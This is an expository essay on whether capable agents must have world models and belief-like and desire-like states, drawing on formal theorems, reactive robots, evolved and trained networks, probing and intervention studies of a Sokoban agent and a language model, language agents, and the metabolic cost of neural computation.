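The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the maximum error at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

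### Agents with only immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the bound requires dividing by zero, so it gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about agents whose goals must all be achieved immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even though its policy places no limits on any transition probability.

Suppose a robot can open a door at the next step by pushing on the door's left or right side. If the robot chooses optimally and pushes the left, we can infer only that the left is at least as likely to work as the right. The chances could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. If both sides are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, and the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The robot only needs to know which action is best. Similarly, a cockroach can respond correctly to a gust of air without any information about how often running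 succeeds.

A single distant goal would not require a model either. In a finite world where the agent can get from any state to any other, it would be certain to reach the goal eventually by wandering at random, and these goals carry no penalty for arriving late. The agent needs to know the odds when a goal requires it to choose in advance between sequences in which something can go wrong.

### Recovering the model of a simulated agent

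Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random activity, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure worked anyway because their average regret was low enough. This is encouraging because a real agent is unlikely to be competent at every goal of a given depth.

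Asking about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the best-trained agents, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with only 500 steps of training, it was still 0.155 at depth 600. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own mistakes, which more questions could not correct.

But these agents had a world model from the start. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training and used those estimates to answer each query. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but only the theorem supports the claim that agents built without a model come to have one.

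### Agents that act at random or cannot tell where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. It shows that an agent can't avoid learning about the world by randomising, provided that δ is less than ½.

The limit exists because a robot could choose between the red and blue buttons by flipping a fair coin. Exactly one of the two outcomes will occur, so the robot has a 50% chance of picking the right button, whatever P is. No policy can have more than a 100% chance, so this robot always does at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices carry no information about the door.

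For agents with a smaller δ, and a goal that involves N pushes, Cifuentes proves that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). With 50 pushes and P = 0.5, this comes to about 0.11 when δ is 0 and 0.18 when δ is 0.4. The corresponding figures for an agent that never randomises are 0.07 and 0.09. As δ approaches ½, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

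Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A door can open exactly three times in ten pushes in 120 orders, and the original proof treats each order as a separate alternative. Each of his goals offers only two alternatives, such as having the door open once or having it stay shut *s* times in a row. If P is 0.3, a perfect robot prefers the second alternative when *s* is 3, because 0.7³ is about 0.34, and the first when *s* is 4, because 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. From those two choices we can infer that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't randomise, this method reduces the error faster as goals get deeper, and the number of goals it needs grows only in proportion to their depth.

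His most surprising result is that the bound for randomising agents still holds for agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the robot needs no skill after it has pressed a button. It can move at random and will eventually push the right door ten times, whether or not it realises this. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and the best choice still depends on P.

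As Cifuentes notes, this result relies on goals about hidden states, which the robot can achieve without knowing that it has. If every state looked the same and the goals referred only to what the robot could observe, an optimal robot would not need to know P. He also warns that the result might be false if there were a penalty for delay. Goals about hidden states make some sense for animals, because a poisonous berry can kill a rabbit whether or not the rabbit can tell that it is poisonous. It is less realistic to have no time limit, since a rabbit that wandered at random until it found its burrow would probably not survive.

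The blind robot also shows that having a world model differs from knowing the current situation, because it knows the odds for every door but not which door is in front of it. A belief-like state has to track how the world currently is, so an agent that can't observe its surroundings clearly needs some memory of what has happened to it.

### When an agent must remember

Nayebi proves results about memory as well as world models. Like Cifuentes, he allows agents to randomise, but he requires only that their regret be low on average. Regret is again the shortfall from the best achievable chance of success, as a fraction of that chance.

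When the agent can see everything, its average error about the transition probabilities is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c,

plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Here δ̄ is the average regret, and *t* and *c* depend on how clear a choice must be before the proof relies on it. With one reasonable setting, *t* is about 1.73 and *c* about 0.67, so an average regret of 0.05 and 1,000 pushes give a maximum error of roughly 0.13. Unlike the bound of Richens and colleagues, this one can't fall below δ̄ however deep the goals are, because *c* is always less than 1. An agent with a low average regret may still know nothing about a few parts of its world.

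For agents that see only part of their surroundings, Nayebi uses goals about future observations, which avoids Cifuentes's difficulty with hidden states. A *test* pairs a series of actions with an observation that may result, such as "go left at the junction and find food". The agent bets on whether the observation will occur, the actions are carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

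If the chance is 80%, the better bet succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so always making the worse bet gives a regret of 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. An agent whose regret on this test is 0.075 must therefore make the worse bet no more than 10% of the time. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret over many tests rarely makes the worse bet except when the chances are close to even. This is not very surprising, since the tasks are themselves predictions, but ordinary tasks can contain the same kind of bet. For example, a robot that turns left in the maze is in effect betting that the food is on the left.

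The agent may not need precise probabilities. It should make the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi constructs two worlds in which every optimal bet is the same although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, an experimenter has to let the agent choose between the test and lotteries with various known chances of success. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, but an average regret of only 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15. The robot deciding whether to go back for another look at the light faced a natural version of this task, because its decision depended on how confident it was.

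The theorem about memory concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation. Suppose a test is likely to succeed after one history, with a probability of at least ½ + γ, and unlikely after the other, with a probability of at most ½ − γ. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way after both, so it will do badly after at least one of them. If the evaluation includes such a confusion with probability q, the agent's average regret must be at least

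q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

In the T-shaped maze, the junction looks the same whichever way the light pointed. If the light is correct 80% of the time, turning left finds food with a probability of 0.8 after a left light and 0.2 after a right light, so γ is 0.3. A robot that forgets the light on every trial has a q of 1, so its average regret must be at least 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. This bound equals its actual shortfall, since it finds the food 50% of the time instead of 80%, which is 37.5% less often. Nayebi's theorem extends this argument to any number of histories and tests, and to agents that confuse only some of the histories in memory.

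### Different tasks require different distinctions

The memory that Nayebi's theorem requires could still be very simple. In the maze, a tendency to turn left would again be enough. The agent has to remember only the differences that its tasks test, and Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind could show that it must remember others.

The theorem requires more of an agent that faces a wider range of tasks. If the robot must sometimes find the food, sometimes avoid it and sometimes point another robot towards it, it must remember the light in each case. But the theorem treats everything the agent remembers as one memory, so a robot could satisfy it with either a single record of where the food is or three separate tendencies, one for each task. The theorem therefore shows that the agent must hold the information, but not that any one state has response breadth. The reason to expect a single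 record is still that it takes less storage and is easier to revise.

Nayebi derives several other consequences for particular families of tasks. If the tasks fall into separate blocks, an agent with low regret must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. He calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't imply that the agent's memory has separate parts, since one undivided memory could preserve them all. He also shows that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tasks must have equivalent memories, apart from how the contents are labeled. This holds only if neither agent remembers anything that the tasks don't require, which is unlikely for an animal.

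Another consequence concerns tasks drawn from several *regimes*, or background conditions. If going to the burrow is usually safe in one season and usually dangerous in another, a rabbit with low regret must have a lasting record of which season it is. Nayebi compares such records to emotions and to internal signals that regulate the body, because they affect behaviour across many tasks. I don't think this makes the records desire-like. In the theorem, the agent has to distinguish the regimes because they change what will happen, so a record of the regime has the direction of fit of a belief.

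These goals also don't require an agent to know every fact about cause and effect. Suppose a red button and a blue button each light a lamp half of the time. In one world, a hidden coin decides whether the lamp will light, whichever button is pressed. In another, the coin decides which button will work. If the robot presses red and the lamp lights, blue would also have lit it in the first world but not in the second. Because each button works half of the time in both worlds, a perfect agent never needs to tell the worlds apart. Nayebi concludes that competence at these tasks can require an agent to know what its actions will lead to, but not in general what would have happened if it had acted differently.

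### Encoded information and used information

The theorems show that a capable agent's policy *encodes* information about the world, in the sense that an observer could work it out from the policy. For a state to be belief-like, the agent must also *use* it to select actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning, or establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

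Suppose a robot has a printed list of which button to press for each value of k. An observer could read P from the point where the list changes from blue to red, but no part of the robot uses P. In this respect, the list is like Millikan's tree rings. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, and 50 pushes for each combination of state, action and next state, the robot would need about 102,000 entries for its first moves, which a cheap computer could store.

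But no robot could store a list covering every possible goal. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. In the same small world, his formula gives about 2 raised to the power 2²⁰⁰ goals of depth 2. An agent that could pursue any of them would have to work out its actions from something much smaller than a list, and a world model is the obvious candidate.

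This is a good argument that very general agents use belief-like states, but it depends on storage limits as well as on the theorems. Cifuentes strengthens the theorems' result by showing that competence at a small set of goals is enough to recover the model. But the smaller the set, the more easily an agent could meet the standard with a list, which weakens the argument.

The term "world model" makes it easy to overlook the difference between encoding a model and using one. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term to everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. If every policy counted, the conclusion that capable agents have world models would be trivial. Richens and colleagues avoid this by requiring accurate transition probabilities, which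 a constant or random policy doesn't provide. But their definition covers only what the policy contains, not how the agent produces the policy.

The procedure also recovers how the world really works, whereas an animal's beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues show that the same method would recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model. Such a model is closer to what psychologists mean by a belief, and the result rests on weaker assumptions than Savage's. But the result assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't be evidence that the agent does. To find out whether an agent uses a state, researchers have to change that state and see what happens, as some have done with trained neural networks.

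### The goals and competence that the theorems assume

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the remaining case, which derives the world model from a policy and a goal. An observer therefore has to know the goal already. An experimenter can give a robot a goal such as having a door open at most three times, but can't give a rabbit that goal.

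The theorems don't explain why an agent would have desire-like states, because the goals come from outside the agent. An agent that can pursue many goals must somehow hold the current goal and combine it with what it knows. A state that did this would be desire-like, but the theorems assume that the agent has this ability. They also treat each goal as either achieved or not, so they don't require the agent to weigh a little food against a lot of safety. The case for desire-like states still has to rest on the variety of an animal's needs and on experiments such as outcome devaluation.

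The theorems also assume broad competence. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result might replace theories on which uncertain resources or complicated social lives led to sophisticated cognition. Simple navigation could be enough, they suggest, if an animal had to succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it. But they prove only that an agent with this competence must encode a model, not that animals have the competence or that it would help them leave more offspring. Sterelny and Godfrey-Smith try to answer those questions by describing the environments in which flexible behaviour is useful.

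The proofs in all three papers also assume, at least when the agent sees everything, that it can get from any state to any other, which is false if the agent can die. In a world with fatal mistakes, an agent may never be able to make the repeated attempts that the goals describe, and the best policy may be to avoid some places altogether. An animal could then do very well while knowing little about what would happen to it there.

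## Agents built without explicit beliefs and desires

The theorems describe what an observer could infer from a capable agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. Researchers can also test whether agents need belief-like and desire-like states by building agents without them and seeing what those agents can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began doing this at MIT in the 1980s. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does better to keep sensing the world than to rely on an internal model of it.

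### Robots, engines and fielders

A conventional robot of the time used its sensors to build a map of the room, planned a route on the map, and then followed it. Brooks instead built robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it. In one early robot, the lowest layer steered away from nearby obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could detect. Higher layers could override lower ones. No layer used a central map, so the robot had no record to correct if somebody moved a chair.

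Another of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. It drove up to anything its scanner identified as can-shaped. The arm reached out when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the rest of the robot that a can was within reach. The hand closed when something interrupted a beam between the fingers. Each action changed the robot's situation in a way that triggered the next.

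In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar point with an older machine, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed nearly constant. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine's load drops and it speeds up, the arms swing higher and a linkage partly closes the throttle, so the engine slows and the arms drop again. An engineer could control the speed in steps, by measuring it, comparing it with the desired speed, and calculating how far to close the throttle, but the governor does none of this.

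At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g/(*l*ω²),

where *l* is the length of the arm, ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 30 cm long, θ is about 34° at 60 turns a minute and 53° at 70. The angle therefore corresponds to the speed, and the throttle responds to the angle, so critics such as the philosopher William Bechtel have said that the angle represents the speed after all. Van Gelder thought this description too crude, because the angle and the speed continually change each other and match only when both have settled. Either way, the angle isn't belief-like, because it does nothing except move one valve. The governor is a detection system with a graded response.

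People sometimes rely on equally simple methods. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a rule that a fielder can use to catch a ball that is already high, which is to keep looking at it and run so that the angle of gaze stays the same. If the angle is 45°, the fielder's horizontal distance from the ball always equals the ball's height above eye level, so the distance shrinks to zero as the ball comes down. The fielder reaches the ball without estimating its speed, direction and spin to calculate where it will land, and doesn't have to allow for the wind, because the wind's effect shows up in the angle.

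These examples strongly suggest that an agent can behave successfully with less internal structure than one might think. An agent in constant contact with the thing that matters doesn't have to form or update a record of it.

### Problems that concern the absent or the abstract

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in *Doing without Representing?* (1994) that such examples come from a favourable class of problems, in which the agent can sense the relevant feature throughout. They called other problems *representation-hungry*. Some of these involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Others require an agent to treat alike things that have little physically in common, such as all the things that are valuable.

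The governor's problem is not representation-hungry, because the engine's speed acts on the arms at every moment. The governor could not slow the engine to prepare for a load change due in ten minutes. Herbert's problem is not representation-hungry either, because the cans are in front of the scanner and have similar shapes. A robot that had to go back for a can it passed an hour ago would need some trace of where the can was. Collecting whatever the office's owner no longer wanted would also be a representation-hungry problem, because old papers, cups and cables have no shape in common.

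The gaze rule works while the ball is in view, but it is useful only once the fielder has decided to go for the ball. In baseball it can be better to let a long foul ball drop, because catching it may let an opponent on third base run home. The fielder can't judge this from the angle of the ball and has to consider the score and what would happen after the catch. Following a simple rule can therefore be one of the actions that belief-like and desire-like states select.

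The reply also has limits. An agent may carry information about something absent without an internal state, as the robot did by keeping close to one wall of the T-shaped maze, and that information may guide only one action.

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, think Brooks's architecture reached insect-level intelligence and then stalled because it is limited to problems that aren't representation-hungry. They add that each new layer makes such a robot harder to design. They instead used simulated evolution to design the controller, then looked for representations inside it.

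### Networks that evolved to catch blocks

In their task, a block falls diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid while an agent on the bottom row moves left, moves right or stays put. The agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four sensors that point straight up, with a two-square gap in the middle. Eight different readings can occur, and only three of them identify the block's size. The agent also has to work out which way the block is drifting, which takes at least two readings.

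Each agent had a network of 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors and ten in between. Marstaller and colleagues tested every network on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction, and scored it without regard to what was inside it. The more successful networks left more copies, with random mutations. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, and there were 200 runs with artificial neural networks and 200 with networks of logic gates.

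Their measure of representation is

R = I(E : M | S),

the information that the agent's internal states M provide about the environment E beyond what its current sensor readings S provide. In the T-shaped maze, a robot that has stored a reading from a perfectly reliable light has an R of 1 bit at the junction, where its sensors reveal nothing about the food. If the light is right 80% of the time, R is about 0.28 bits. While the robot is still looking at the light, a copy of the reading adds nothing, so R is zero. For the same reason, a camera's picture of what is in front of it doesn't count as a representation.

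R increased with success over the generations in both kinds of network. Evolution produced an agent that made no mistakes in 18 of the 200 runs with logic gates, while the best neural network was right 77 times out of 80. The logic-gate agents' movements came to depend less on current sensor readings and more on internal states. Both kinds of network held more information about the world two steps earlier than about its present state, as one might expect when the block's direction becomes clear only over time.

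At the end of the runs, though, a higher R tended to go with better performance only among the logic-gate agents (a rank correlation of 0.55), not among the neural networks (−0.10, *p* = 0.15). Marstaller and colleagues speculate that their neural networks had more trouble storing information.

R also can't distinguish a belief-like state from a command. M includes both motor and hidden nodes, so a node that had just committed the agent to moving left would raise R if the block was usually on the left. In this task, the agent uses its information about the block only to catch or avoid that block. The experiment therefore shows that selection for success can produce internal memory without anyone designing it, but not that the memory has response breadth.

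### Networks trained only to predict reward

Training can have a similar effect within a single network. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink failed to come on 10% of trials. A mouse that applied Bayes' theorem would start out 90% confident that a drink was coming. Its confidence would fall to 82% by the time half of the drinks would normally have arrived, and to 47% by the time nine in ten would have arrived.

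Hennig and colleagues trained *recurrent* networks, whose activity at each step depends on their activity at the step before. The networks had 50 units and learned to output one number, the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The researchers then used a *probe*, a statistical model that estimates a quantity from a network's activity. Here the quantity was the control theorist's belief state, a set of probabilities for 25 hidden states that represent how far the trial has progressed.

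| Task | Variance in the belief state explained before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The drink always came | 38% | 61% |
| The drink sometimes failed to come | 41% | 67% |

The networks learned to predict a single number, which could not by itself have supplied 25 probabilities. Their activity also changed over time roughly as a belief state should. The longest wait for a drink was 14 time steps, and the shortest gap between a drink and the next odour was 10, so an odour should affect the belief state for longer than a drink does. Odours did affect activity for longer than drinks in every trained network with 50 units, but not in the untrained ones.

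However, networks with only two units learned to predict reward just as well, although a probe could recover much less of the belief state from them. Some large networks with random, untrained connections did nearly as well once the researchers fitted an output to them. A network therefore doesn't need to encode the full belief state to do this task.

Dopamine neuron activity in mice resembles the errors of a model that predicts reward from belief states, which suggested that mice compute such states. But the networks produced nearly the same errors without being explicitly trained to compute beliefs, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that mice do. These tasks also can't show belief-like states selecting actions, because neither the mice nor the networks could affect the reward.

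### What a probe can miss

The untrained networks illustrate why decoding information from an agent doesn't show that the agent uses it. Activity in a large random network reflects past inputs in many different ways, and a probe can pick out whichever combination of this activity matches the belief state, even if the rest of the network never uses that combination.

A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If it can solve a maze, it can find the correct route from a picture of the maze alone, so its success doesn't show whether the agent has a plan. Researchers can reduce this problem by using weak probes and by checking whether the same probe does as well with the raw input.

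Intervention can test whether a decoded state affects behaviour, which better decoding can't do. The experimenter changes the internal state while leaving the input alone, and sees whether behaviour changes as the decoded content predicts. The change in behaviour has to be specific, because almost any damage to a network will affect what it does. If a state represents "the left route is closed", inducing it should make the agent go right, not just make it clumsy. Comparing the effect with that of equally large random changes to the state can show whether the content matters.

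### Changing a game-playing agent's plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Its designers gave it no explicit world model and no planning procedure. It learned from reward over 250 million moves, using a three-layer recurrent network that updates its internal state three times before each move.

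Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever will, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Their linear probes took as input only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for a given square, and had 160 adjustable parameters. They predicted these directions far better than equivalent probes given the puzzle itself.

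Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent seemed to drop a short route that would not work and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became more accurate.

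The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. In 200 puzzles, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push the last box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short route. The researchers altered its activity so that squares on the short route registered as "never" and the first square of the long route registered the appropriate direction. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

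| Layer altered | Agent walked the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushed the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random patterns varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the control figures are rough. Even so, the decoded states clearly influence what the agent does. The effect also extends beyond the altered squares. The researchers marked a direction only at the start of the long route, but the agent completed the rest and still solved the puzzle. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route.

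It is less clear that these states are belief-like. The representation "A box will go right from here" both predicts what will happen and helps make it happen, so it resembles the human intentions that Millikan classes as pushmi-pullyu representations. The agent also has only one goal. The experiment didn't test whether it could use its knowledge of the puzzle for another goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets, so it didn't separate what the agent knows from what it pursues. It does show that an agent can learn to plan ahead without a built-in model or planner. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in another kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

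### Maps and plans in a language model

A language model can take a new goal from its instructions, so researchers can look for states in it that serve more than one goal. Zhu suggests that such systems may have something like a world model because the text they learn to predict describes actions and their consequences. The same training can therefore teach them both what to do and what would happen as a result.

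In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on navigating grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received each complete grid as text, including the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time. The researchers examined the model's internal activity just before and just after it reasoned in writing about each move.

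Before the reasoning, a small neural network used as a probe could label about 70% of the squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe labeled only 39.1% correctly on those grids. The decoded maps were blurred and showed walls poorly, but they placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. Accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

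A second probe predicted up to ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve only 0.1%, but a guess based on the assumption that paths often run straight would also beat that. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the grid as a whole towards its next step.

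They also tested whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given its own picture of the grid, as decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of its bad moves would have been good if the decoded map had been correct, as one would expect of an agent that acts sensibly on false beliefs. But about 87% of the model's moves fitted the true grid, while 82.5% fitted the decoded map. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered, so some of the apparent false beliefs may be errors in the probe.

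The interventions were less successful than those in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of the model with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in every layer at once did change the move, but only when they did this at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes from the text of the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so the change there reveals little about which internal states the model uses. The information may be spread over many layers, as the researchers suspect, but for now the evidence that the model uses the decoded map is much weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban agent uses its plan.

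Some of the behavioural results are relevant to desire-like states. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its tendency to go for the key resembles a habit because it persists when the key is no longer useful. The model can therefore act on a goal from its instructions and still respond to a cue unrelated to that goal.

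The researchers chose fully visible grids partly because language models did badly when fog covered the squares they hadn't yet seen. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, which the researchers describe as a frontier model, returned to areas they had already explored and headed for dead ends they had already found. The foggy grids are the more representation-hungry problem, but the models could consult a written history of the run, so their difficulty was in using that record.

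### Beliefs and desires in written files

Some designers have put beliefs and desires back into agents as text. A *language agent* combines a language model with a program that stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as sentences and feeds the relevant ones to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on most theories of belief and desire, such agents have both. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, then invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan.

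*Dispositionalists* hold that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *Interpretationists* hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. The party planner seems to meet both standards, since its many conversations would be hard to explain unless it wanted the party to happen. *Representationalists* also require certain internal states, which in Jerry Fodor's version must have content and causal powers and must largely fit the ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the agent's stored sentences have content and affect what it does, and that one can predict its behaviour by reading them.

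On a few theories, language agents may not have beliefs or desires. Some of these theories require a capacity for conscious experience, which is a separate matter from function. The more relevant objection comes from *psychofunctionalism*, which defines belief and desire by the roles they play in the best scientific account of human thinking. A language agent works so differently from a human brain that a psychofunctionalist may deny that it has either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention the usual complaint that this view is chauvinistic, since it could exclude any creature whose mind works differently from ours. The complaint is fair when the question is what a state does, because a state can track the world and guide many actions without working as it does in people.

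The objection is right that a label doesn't settle what role a state plays. A sentence that begins "You desire" is only one influence on what the language model produces. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, went off course towards a useless key despite instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. To check the role of the sentence about the party, an experimenter could replace it with a wish to be left alone and keep the agent's memories the same. If the agent then used what it remembered of its neighbours' routines to avoid them, the same memories would be serving a different end, as Papineau's test requires.

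## What internal states cost in energy, time and computation

A language agent that searches its stored memories before it acts uses computing time that a fixed script would not. An animal that keeps and consults a record uses food as well as time. Researchers measure at least four separate demands on resources, in different units, and an animal can face one of them without the others.

| Cost | What researchers measure | Usual units |
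|---|---|---|
| Building the machinery | Extra tissue, and what animals bred to have it lose elsewhere | Grams of brain or gut, surviving larvae, offspring |
| Running it | Energy that neurons use when they signal and when they rest | Watts, or ATP molecules per signal or per bit |
| Learning what goes into it | Energy that an animal uses, or survival and eggs that it loses, after training | Joules, hours of life, eggs |
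| Delay at the moment of choice | How long a choice takes, or how many possibilities the agent compares | Seconds, or number of steps |

A rabbit's brain uses energy even while the rabbit sleeps, but deliberation delays the rabbit only when it has a choice to make.

### Energy per signal and per bit

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The cost of communication in the brain* (MacVicar, Wicki-Stordeur and Bernier, 2017). Gram for gram, it uses about 12 times as much energy as the rest of the body. It runs on roughly 20 watts, or about 400 kilocalories a day.

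Cells carry energy in ATP (adenosine triphosphate), so neuroscientists often use it to measure energy use. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how rat grey matter uses energy, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. The review *Synapses* gives their breakdown. Action potentials, the electrical spikes that travel along a neuron, took 47% of the energy, and the currents they set off in receiving neurons took 34%. Keeping cells charged at rest took 13%, and the remaining 6% went to recycling transmitter chemicals and moving calcium.

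Attwell and Laughlin extrapolated the energy used by a spike from the squid giant axon, which is less efficient than vertebrate axons. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a more recent review, reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Early estimates of the brain's energy use also assumed too low a rate of transmitter release at synapses, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. Both corrections reduce the share of energy attributed to spikes and increase the share attributed to synapses.

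Estimates of the energy used by a single spike vary widely. Attwell and Laughlin's figure, used in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, is 384 million ATP molecules. A later analysis by Howarth and colleagues, cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, lowers it to about 119 million. That analysis attributes about 20% of grey matter's energy use to spikes and about 50% to their effects on receiving neurons. Peter Lennie's estimate, cited in *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*, is 2.4 billion, about 20 times the revised figure. Some of the gap probably comes from what each estimate counts, since a spike also triggers activity at many synapses.

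In 1998, Laughlin and colleagues estimated the energy that blowflies use to process visual information. *Brain activity and cognition* reports their result as about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The article converts this to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 60 times the energy that 10,000 ATP molecules release, so the figure is only a rough guide.

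The energy a neuron uses per bit also depends on how much information it is sending. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) reports recordings from light-sensitive cells in four species of fly. Even in the dark, a cell used about 20% of its maximum energy to stay ready to respond. If the rest rose in proportion to the information sent, a cell working at a tenth of its top rate would use 28% of its maximum energy, almost three times as much per bit as at its top rate. Neurons that respond only to rare events therefore use a lot of energy per bit, whether they serve a reflex or a belief-like state.

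### Breeding for better learning and bigger brains

One way to find out what an ability takes to build is to breed animals for it and see what else changes. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept flies for 51 generations under conditions that favoured learning. They let the flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later, they offered both jellies without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Within 20 generations, the selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer than unselected ones.

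In 2003, Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from lines bred for better learning competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. Crossing the replicate lines with one another did not remove the difference, so inbreeding is an unlikely cause. Flies have this kind of disadvantage whether or not they ever use their ability to learn (Mery and Kawecki, 2004, *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*).

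Selection for learning also shortened the flies' adult lives, according to *Learning ability and longevity*, and flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is less likely to be a coincidence. But *What are the costs of learning?* reports only modest trade-offs in parasitic wasps that had evolved to learn quickly within ten generations of selection. Earlier work had found that these wasps' brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps.

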